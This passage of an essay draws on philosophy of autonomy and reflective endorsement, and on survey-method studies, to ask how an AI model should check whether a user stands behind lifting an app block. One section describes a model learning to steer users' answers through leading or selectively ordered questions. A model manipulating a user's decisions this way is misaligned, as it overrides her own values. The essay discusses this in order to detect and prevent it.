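Another response is to say that one kind of reflection is best and the rest don't count. *Full-information* accounts of a person's good take this approach, and Shemmer's *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011) traces how they developed. The simplest view is that something is good for you if you desire it, which fails for someone who wants a drug without knowing its long-term effects. So philosophers added information about the object, then information about all the alternatives, then the ability to understand it, then first-hand experience of every life open to you. With all this added, the informed person may be so unlike you that what she wants for herself is irrelevant to your good. A labourer's informed self, who has discovered the joy of proving theorems, may long for a hard mathematics problem that would be no use to the labourer.

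Peter Railton therefore treated the informed self as an adviser, so that your good is what she would want you to want in your actual situation. Shemmer objects that this adviser needs some standard for adapting her tastes to your circumstances. Benevolence can't be that standard, because it means promoting your well-being, which the theory is meant to define. Shemmer also imagines an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require, and who then wants you to convert too. You might reasonably decline. Likewise, the user's informed self might have given up her phone altogether and want the user to do the same.

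The objections most relevant to reflective questions concern how the information is presented. Richard Brandt had proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. David Velleman replied in 1988 that the same facts can be presented to a person in different words and images, which move her differently, so vivid exposure doesn't determine a single reaction. For example, "two hours of scrolling" and "two hours of catching up with people" could both accurately describe last Tuesday. Velleman's objection is close to saying that even an idealised person would be subject to wording effects.

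Sobel (1994) concludes in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the whole approach is unworkable. *Against utilitarianism*, the blogger gwern's outline of Sobel's argument, distinguishes two ways someone could experience different lives first-hand. She could live them one after another while remembering the earlier ones, or she could forget each one before starting the next.

Living the options one after the other makes their order matter. Suppose the user tries a month with the block and a month without it. She would rate each month 6 out of 10 on its own, but the second gains a point for being a change, so she will prefer whichever comes second. Forgetting the first month before starting the second would avoid this, but she would then have two judgements, each made with experience of only one month, and they may conflict. She would still need a way to weigh them, which the theory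 was supposed to provide.

According to Norlin (1995), Connie Rosati made a related argument about character. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream leaves your tastes as they were, but choosing between a life of close attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness decides which sensibilities you will have. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so adaptable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Rosati adds that you may not care what this adviser wants, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-lover would like her to.

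Norlin thinks Rosati hasn't shown that the adviser is impossible, and notes that her arguments apply only to literally full information. A theory that asked what you would want if you knew everything *you* are capable of knowing might avoid them. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends the full version, partly by counting a person's ideals among her present motives, so that her informed self can judge what kind of person to be. In any case, the objection about character has less force for a month of phone use than for choosing a career or deciding whether to have children, because a quiet month won't turn the user into someone she can't recognise.

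The modest version is also the only one an assistant could use, since nobody answering a question at eleven at night will first live through two months. But it brings back the original problem. She could become as well informed as possible by bedtime in many ways, such as hearing about her friend first or her morning meeting first. Lewis's question about which conditions are ideal is another form of the question about which prompts are fair.

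The outline of Sobel's argument also includes David Enoch's challenge to idealising. We make sure a watch's battery is charged because the reading is supposed to match the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the reading determined the time, we would have no reason to care about the battery. Likewise, if a user's reflective verdict creates her endorsement, it is unclear why the reflection has to be calm, informed and fairly prompted. A reasonable answer is that good conditions can matter for reasons other than accuracy. For example, we object when one captain rigs a coin toss, even though there was no right result beforehand. On that view, fair prompting protects the user from other people's control over her decision rather than from error about her own mind.

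### Accepting that there may be no answer

Philosophers who define value by our dispositions face the problem that people's responses may not converge. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls this a recurring problem. One reader, commenting on the outline of Sobel, proposes accepting such disagreement within a single person. If some of a person's informed selves would recommend one course and some the other, the two courses may be incomparable for her, much as some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald.

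This seems the most accurate description of the user who has never thought about exceptions, and it doesn't imply that her choices are empty. Other claims about her can still be settled. Every fair prompt might lead her to approve of hearing from a sick friend and disapprove of scrolling until three, even though different fair prompts lead her to different answers about lifting the block as a whole. The regress is also less damaging, because two clearly fair prompts that lead to different answers are enough to show that a view is unsettled. But to say that a view is settled, we would still need to know that no fair prompt outside our sample would lead to a different answer.

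Anthropic's instruction that reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection has no clear application when it is neither true nor false that she would. The assistant then needs a different basis for acting, and Christman's distinction between two kinds of authority offers one. A person has *epistemic* authority when we let her speak for herself because she knows herself best. She can also have the authority to speak for her own values whether or not she knows herself well. Christman concedes that people are often wrong about what moves them, but says "you always get to speak for yourself on such matters".

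On this basis, the assistant may lift the block because she asked and it is her phone, without claiming to have found out what she would want at her best. Christman was writing about citizens who defend their views in public, where others can reply and may change their minds. An assistant that picks the question, hears the answer and acts within seconds gives her much less protection. Her right to decide gives the assistant good reason to do what she says, and just as much reason not to pick a question to get a particular answer.

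### Making up one's mind

The discussion so far has treated a newly formed endorsement as second best to one that already existed. Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) gives a reason to doubt this. When someone asks whether you think it will rain, you answer by looking at the sky rather than by introspecting, and in doing so you make up your mind. Moran thinks attitudes generally work this way when a person stands in the right relation to them. Someone who could learn what she wants only by studying her own behaviour, as an outsider might, would be estranged from her wants.

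If Moran is right, "Do you stand behind this?" is properly a request to decide. The user answers by thinking about sleep, her friend and the promise she made herself. The view she reaches is hers, even if it didn't exist a minute earlier, because she reached it for those reasons and will take responsibility for it. Whether the question retrieved or created her endorsement then matters less than whether she made up her own mind.

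In papers he collected in 1985, Charles Taylor argued that putting a feeling into words partly shapes it, so that describing a feeling is partly discovering it and partly deciding what it is. Suppose the user comes to describe the restlessness she feels after scrolling as loneliness. The feeling then changes, and she would rather call someone than look at the feed. On Taylor's view, the feeling was not fully formed before she described it, but she could still describe it wrongly, and a better description could free her from a worse one.

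Christman similarly holds that people partly construct themselves when they argue for a view in public, because they commit themselves to what they have said even if they were mistaken about their motives. He also takes seriously the harm that reflection can do. In one of his examples, a woman comes to breakfast and announces that she has been reflecting on whether her relationship is worth it. Even if she has decided that it is, her partner may well be shaken, and reflection can similarly shake the person who does it.

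His other example is the hero of Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, who loves his cousin Sue but is still married to someone else. On reflection, Jude tells himself that he feels only a friend's concern for a relative. If someone had asked him whether he stood behind his feelings, he would have given a sincere and considered answer that his jealousy and cold sweats contradicted. So an answer reached by making up one's mind can be a rationalisation, and we need Taylor's claim that descriptions can be wrong to explain what is wrong with Jude's. The assistant's choice of words also matters, because if it offers "addicted" before she has found "lonely", it may shape the same feeling into something else. The people who explained answers they had never given, and still leaned towards them a week later, were also making up their minds about an opinion put in front of them.

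### Engineered values

Alfred Mele built his best-known cases to show that a person can pass any test of her present attitudes and still lack autonomy. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), he describes two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works extremely hard and chose that life after thinking it over. Beth is just as able but has other interests. Their dean wants more from Beth, so he hires brainwashers, who study Ann and secretly give Beth the same values overnight. Beth wakes up devoted to her work, and when she reflects, she endorses this devotion as wholeheartedly as Ann endorses hers.

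Beth has the second-order volitions that Frankfurt requires. She may give the same answer to every fair prompt, so checking for unanimity doesn't detect the problem. Christman's historical test may not detect it either. The kidnapped revolutionary would disown her cause if she learned how she came by it, but Beth, judging with her new values, might be grateful to the dean. Christman could say that Beth's reflection doesn't count because the brainwashing guaranteed its outcome. That is a good reply, but he would have to explain why an ordinary upbringing is different, since we all judge our upbringing by values we got from it.

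Mele himself answers that the brainwashers *bypassed* Beth's capacities for controlling her mental life. Unlike Ann, she had no chance to weigh her values as she acquired them, or to resist them. Moran's view needs a similar condition, because Beth also answers by considering her reasons, even though she didn't acquire those reasons through her own thinking.

### Helping someone decide and steering her

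Asking the user a single question is very different from brainwashing her, because she is awake, can object, and draws on values she already had when she answers. Even so, the bypassing test doesn't give a clear result. When a question makes her lost evenings easier to recall than her friend's message, she reasons for herself, but with considerations she didn't select, and she usually won't notice the selection. If the assistant mentions her earlier self every night for a year, she may become as devoted to her block as Beth is to philosophy, even though each question is fair and each answer is her own.

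This looks like steering because the influence all runs one way. What the assistant would have done if she had answered differently may be a better test than the size of the influence. Someone helping her decide would ask a question and accept either answer, while someone steering her would keep asking questions until the block stayed on. The outcome would then depend more on the questioner's aim than on her values, even if every sentence were true.

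An assistant can steer in this sense without anyone intending it. If its developer trained it to get more people to keep their blocks, it could have learned to ask about earlier selves more often simply because those questions worked. One conversation wouldn't reveal this, but comparing the assistant's questions across many users might.

Christman's historical test can also be applied to the assistant's question, since the question is now part of how her endorsement came about. As a further check, the assistant could be open about this influence and say, "I reminded you why you set this. If I'd asked about tonight instead, you might have answered differently." If she feels tricked, her answer was probably not worth much. If she says that she knows, and still wants the block on, she has taken the influence into account, which Beth never had the chance to do before her values changed. Shemmer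 requires, at a minimum, that an ideal adviser be able to justify her advice to the person, or at least to someone the person has good reason to trust. Similarly, an assistant that couldn't comfortably explain why it chose its question should ask a different one.

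## Checking whether an answer survives a change of wording

An assistant that tells the user "If I'd asked about tonight instead, you might have answered differently" makes a claim that its developers can test. A *wording-robustness check* tests whether a person gives the same answer to other fair wordings of a question. No experiment can decide which wordings are fair, so developers have to judge that themselves.

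### Seven checks

| Check | What it looks like for the app block | Result that should raise doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Record the earlier view | Save her request, and anything she wrote when she set the block, before asking a reflective question | She drops a view she had stated and can't say what was wrong with it |
| Paraphrase | "Do you stand behind lifting the block?" or "Do you approve of lifting the block?" | The answers differ |
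| Reverse the question | "Should the block come off tonight?" or "Should the block stay on tonight?" | Yes to both, or no to both |
| Swap the order | Mention her sleep and then her friend, or her friend and then her sleep | The answer follows the order |
| Rotate the identity | Address her as a planner, a friend or an employee, then ask the same closing question | The answer follows the role |
| Offer "no settled view" | Add "or haven't you decided?" | Many of the yeses or noes disappear |
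| Compare with other choices | Look at what she did on similar evenings | Her conduct doesn't fit her answer |

The user's earlier view is the easiest to lose. Asking for her view in advance could create one, so the assistant should keep what she has already volunteered. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, tested a writing assistant that went further and wouldn't draft any text until the writer had put a position and at least one supporting argument into the essay. People who used it spent longer writing than people with an ordinary chatbot, but they finished a later task faster and took about as long overall.

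A paraphrase is useful only if it means the same thing as the original question. "Are you comfortable with this?" is a poor substitute for "Do you stand behind this?", because people can be comfortable with things they disapprove of. Developers could show both versions to a separate group of people and drop the pair if many of them think the two questions differ in meaning.

Reversing a question can show whether some users would say yes to both versions or no to both. Suppose half of users are asked "Should the block come off tonight?" and 60% say yes, while the other half are asked "Should the block stay on tonight?" and 55% say yes. The figures add up to 115%, so, setting sampling error aside, at least 15 in 100 users would say yes to both, perhaps because agreeing is easier than disagreeing. If the figures had added up to 85%, at least 15 in 100 would have said no to both, as indifferent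 people did when researchers asked about forbidding speeches and about allowing them.

Order is the simplest thing to vary. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviews AI systems that conduct voice surveys and notes that they can randomise the order of both the questions and the answer choices.

Every version of the identity check needs to end with the same question. "Do you want to be there for your friends?" and "Do you want to be sharp at work tomorrow?" are about different things, so different answers to them don't show that the wording affected the user. Developers should vary only the lead-in, then ask everyone whether the block should be removed.

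Offering an undecided option can show which answers were weak. Suppose 60% of users say yes to lifting the block and 40% say no. When the question adds "or haven't you decided?", 35% say yes, 35% say no and 30% say they haven't decided. Yes answers fell by 25 points and no answers by only 5, so most of the undecided users had apparently been saying yes.

### Testing a question and testing a user

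A split ballot, where each user hears only one wording, can show that wording affects answers, but not whether it changed a particular user's answer. It can also miss changes that cancel out. Suppose a reminder of their earlier selves persuades 15 in 100 users to keep a block they would otherwise have lifted, and irritates another 15 into lifting a block they would have kept. The reminder has changed the answers of 30 in 100 users, but the totals are the same as they would be without it.

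Asking the same user twice can reveal changes like these and gives evidence about her in particular, though she remembers what she said the first time. Waiting a week makes her memory less of a problem, but by then her friend may have recovered or her work may have got busier.

A better design combines the two methods. Developers ask a large group of users about their blocks, then ask again a week later. A random half get the same question, and the rest get a reworded one. Memory and changed circumstances should affect both halves about equally, so any extra changes in answers in the reworded half are probably due to the wording.

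### How often people change their answers anyway

The half who hear the same question twice are essential, because people often contradict themselves even when the question stays the same. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* with choices about kidney transplants. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise.

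People departed from their own usual choice about 10 to 18% of the time on controversial pairs, compared with 1% or less on pairs where nearly everyone agreed. The two studies were small, with 19 and 52 people, and many of those recruited had dropped out. Even so, only five of the 52 were consistent on all six pairs.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. In the larger study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. On the controversial pairs, they also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. They were least consistent when their other answers implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims. We should therefore expect a user who is torn about her block to waver, however carefully she thinks.

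The 10 to 18% figure understates how often two answers will conflict. If someone picks the same patient 86% of the time and each answer is independent, the chance that two of her answers disagree is:

$$2 \times 0.86 \times 0.14 \approx 0.24$$

Participants varied widely in consistency, which brings the average down to roughly 20%. A developer estimating how many users will contradict themselves when asked twice should use this kind of figure rather than the share of answers that differ from a person's usual one.

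Now suppose that 12% of users change their answer when they hear the same question again, and 30% change it when they hear a new wording. The effect of the wording is the difference:

$$0.30 - 0.12 = 0.18$$

The wording accounts for 18 of the 30 points, and the other 12 would have appeared anyway. A developer who skipped the comparison would attribute all 30 to the wording. With 500 users in each half, the 95% interval around the 18 points would run from about 13 to 23, but with 50 in each half it would run from about 2 to 34, which is too wide to be much use.

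The number of people whose usual answer depends on the wording is a little higher than 18 in 100, because random changes sometimes hide the effect. If the new wording would normally lead a user from yes to no, a random slip can turn her answer back into a yes. Let $w$ be the share of users whose usual answer differs between the wordings, and assume that random changes are equally common for everyone:

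$$0.30 = 0.88w + 0.12(1-w)$$

This gives a $w$ of about 0.24.

Developers would need to measure the 12% separately for each kind of question. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* reports that people repeat their answers more reliably when they pick the best and worst items from a set than when they rank them.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version of the kidney study and analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, people changed their answers to repeated pairs about 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Some participants seemed to settle over time on a simpler rule that used fewer features of the patients, while other participants' changes looked random. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow changes that come from more thought but ignore those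 that come from tiredness or inattention.

Subtracting the 12% removes both kinds of change, which is right for measuring the effect of a wording but doesn't help an assistant decide which of one user's two answers to follow. Timing is one clue, since a reversal within a few minutes is less likely to reflect new experience than one after two weeks of living with the block, but her reasons are a better clue.

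### How little a leading question proves

A *leading question* is one whose wording favours an answer, such as "You still stand behind this block, don't you?" Suppose that 80% of users who endorse their block say yes to this, and so do 50% of those who don't. If a user is equally likely to be in either group before she answers, the chance that she endorses the block after saying yes is:

$$P(\text{endorses} \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{0.80 \times 0.5}{0.80 \times 0.5 + 0.50 \times 0.5} \approx 0.62$$

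Her yes raised the assistant's estimate of the chance that she is an endorser from 50% to only 62%. If the assistant had instead asked a plainer question, to which 75% of endorsers and 20% of the others say yes, her yes would have raised the estimate to 79%.

People who endorse their block say yes to the plainer question less often than to the leading one, but each yes is stronger evidence of endorsement. An endorser is 3.75 times as likely as someone else to say yes to the plainer question, but only 1.6 times as likely to say yes to the leading one. It would take almost three independent yeses to the leading question to provide as much evidence as one yes to the plainer one.

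A no to the leading question is much more informative than a yes, because the user has resisted the leading wording. It lowers the chance that she endorses the block from 50% to 29%, nearly as far as a no to the plainer question, which lowers it to 24%.

These calculations assume that every user has a stance. Suppose instead that a third endorse the block, a third don't, and a third have no settled view. If 70% of the undecided users say yes to the leading question, only 40% of the yeses come from users who endorse the block. If the plainer question also includes the option "I haven't decided", and only 15% of the undecided users still say yes, that share rises to 68%. Still, the assistant can't tell from this calculation whether a particular user endorsed her block before it asked.

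The percentages are invented, and real ones would be hard to get. To measure how often endorsers say yes, developers need another way to identify endorsers, such as a decision users wrote down weeks earlier.

### Rules for AI interviewers

Payne and colleagues meant their "building code" to reduce faults in how people construct preferences. They argue that the code should depend on the purpose of the measurement, and they distinguish prediction from design. If the assistant wants to predict whether the user will lift her block on an ordinary evening, it should ask under ordinary conditions, including when she is tired. If it is helping her design a rule for the rest of the month, it should make sure she has thought about her friend, her work and her sleep.

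*Who Thinks First?* gives a recent example of detailed rules for how an assistant asks questions. In the study, 398 people wrote essays about the four-day working week, some with an assistant whose instructions had a section headed "No Leading Questions". The instructions barred it from asking questions that contained or implied an answer, asking whether the writer had considered an issue they hadn't mentioned, or assuming that a particular consequence was relevant. They also told it not to "strategically sequence questions" to lead the writer towards a position.

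Under these rules, the assistant couldn't ask the user, "Would the you who set this block agree?" unless she had brought up her earlier self. It couldn't mention her friend either, even if she had forgotten that he was in hospital. This is a drawback, because people left out nearly half of their relevant objectives when nobody prompted them. A reasonable compromise is to ask an open question, record the answer, and only then mention what she may have missed.

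Rules like these are also hard to follow. In a sample conversation from the study, a writer was puzzled by the word "small" in a description of a trial's effects on sleep. The assistant showed the writer a sentence with a specific measurement, then asked how that number shaped their understanding of the word. This was helpful, but the question implied where to find the answer. We can't tell from one conversation how often this happened.

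In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) gave human and AI interviewers the same guidelines, which included avoiding leading questions, asking one thing at a time and accepting a refusal to answer. In a screenshot of their chat interface, someone says they were about 20 when they first thought about the green transition, and the interviewer asks what specific event or experience at that age led to it. The question assumes there was such an event and invites the person to find one, though there may not have been one.

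An AI interviewer's behaviour also depends on its *system prompt*, the standing instructions a developer gives it. Tirumala and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jing Wei and others in which different system prompts dramatically changed how an AI interviewer behaved and what it asked. A wording check therefore applies only to the prompt and model tested, and developers should repeat it when they change either. They could also limit what varies, as Guven and colleagues did by writing the main questions themselves and letting the AI generate only follow-ups, with some rephrasing to fit earlier answers.

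Asking users whether the assistant seemed neutral can't replace these checks. Respondents in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) rated their AI interviewer as clear and impartial on average, but people can't compare a question with alternative wordings they never heard.

### What people say and what they later choose

If an answer reflects a stance that guides a person's decisions, it should help predict those decisions. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) tested this with 46 adults. An AI interviewer asked each participant ten open questions about their life and personality, then three to five more based on their answers. Participants then chose what they would do in 25 dilemmas with no correct answer. GPT-5, a model from 2025, read each participant's transcript and predicted their choices.

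| What the prediction used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The full interview | 40.0% |
| No information about the person | 39.2% |
| The most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% |

An hour of conversation made almost no difference. The results are consistent with a small benefit, of at most about three percentage points.

The wrong predictions seem to stem mainly from what the interviews contained. Another AI model examined 453 of them, and in 85% it found nothing in the transcript that pointed to the person's actual choice over the alternatives. The follow-up questions did make it easier to identify participants' self-reported personality types, but people had mostly described themselves in general terms. Similarly, a user can sincerely say that she values her friends and her sleep without indicating which should take priority tonight.

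Follow-up questions tailored to each person also did no better than four fixed ones (40.2% and 39.4% among the 26 people who answered both). This helps anyone who wants to test wordings in advance, because fixed questions are much easier to test. However, participants answered each dilemma only once. If they would often have contradicted themselves when asked again, as people did with the kidney patients, even a perfect interview couldn't have predicted every choice.

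People's past choices can predict their later choices better than their descriptions of their preferences can. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) asked 267 people to make 13 choices between lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The participants later made 13 similar choices. An agent given only a person's earlier choices predicted 74% of the later ones, compared with 71% for an agent given only the written instructions and 65% for one given no information about the person. Two well-chosen past choices were as useful for prediction as the instructions.

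People had trouble putting their preferences into words. When an AI model wrote the instructions from a person's choices instead, accuracy rose to 73%. People also weren't clearly better than chance at judging which method suited them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the agent that predicted them better, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

These results suggest that the assistant should look at what the user did on similar evenings. But opening an app every night is a poor sign of endorsing it, even if choosing a lottery is a fairly good sign of wanting it. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that people's choices and stated preferences can diverge when they give too much weight to the present, and that it may then be unclear what they truly prefer. What the user did about her own scrolling is more useful evidence. If she lifted the block for her friend last week and switched it back on an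 hour later without a reminder, that fits a view that messages are fine and feeds aren't.

Su, Liu and Hu recommend asking about past behaviour in situations that closely resemble the decision, rather than about ideals. The assistant could ask, "Last time you lifted it for a friend, what happened?" Their own fixed questions partly took this approach and didn't improve the predictions, so the idea still needs testing.

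### Limits of asking again

If the user gives the same answer to a second wording, she may just be repeating herself. If she changes her answer, she may have assumed that being asked again meant the first one was wrong. Consistency is also weak evidence that she already held the view, since people can give answers that fit together but all depend on an arbitrary starting point.

Several wordings can also share the same flaw. Suppose the assistant opens by mentioning the evenings she lost to scrolling, then asks three differently worded questions about the block. She may answer all three with those evenings in mind. If two yeses to the leading question were independent, they would raise the chance that she endorses the block from 50% to 72%. If the second yes only repeats the effect of the opening remark, the chance stays at 62%, where it was after the first yes. To avoid this, developers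 need to vary the opening of the conversation as well as the wording of the question.

Each check also takes up the user's time. Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026), in *SparkMe*, build this cost into an AI interviewer, which scores an interview as:

$$U = \alpha C - \beta L + \gamma E$$

Here $C$ is how well the interview covers the planned topics, $E$ is how well it covers relevant topics that the person raises, and $L$ is the burden of answering. The researcher sets the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Repeating a question in new words adds to $L$ without covering a new topic, so an interviewer with this objective would have no reason to do it. A developer who wanted wording checks would have to add a term for reliability.

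Some evidence suggests that people tire of AI interviewers' questions. In the study by Guven and colleagues, interviews took about the same time with either kind of interviewer, but the AI asked more than twice as many questions. Participants used the skip button 22 times, always with the AI. They may have found its questions repetitive or felt freer to refuse a machine.

Few users want to answer seven versions of a question late at night, so most of the checks belong in split ballots, where each user hears only one version. The assistant can then use the wording that held up best. Boerstler and colleagues think that asking once is enough when people have clear preferences or when 80 to 90% stability is acceptable. They contrast choosing a snack with deciding who gets a kidney. Lifting a block for one evening is closer to choosing a snack, because the user can restore it. If she asked the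 assistant to delete her account and ten years of messages, it would be worth asking her again in the morning.
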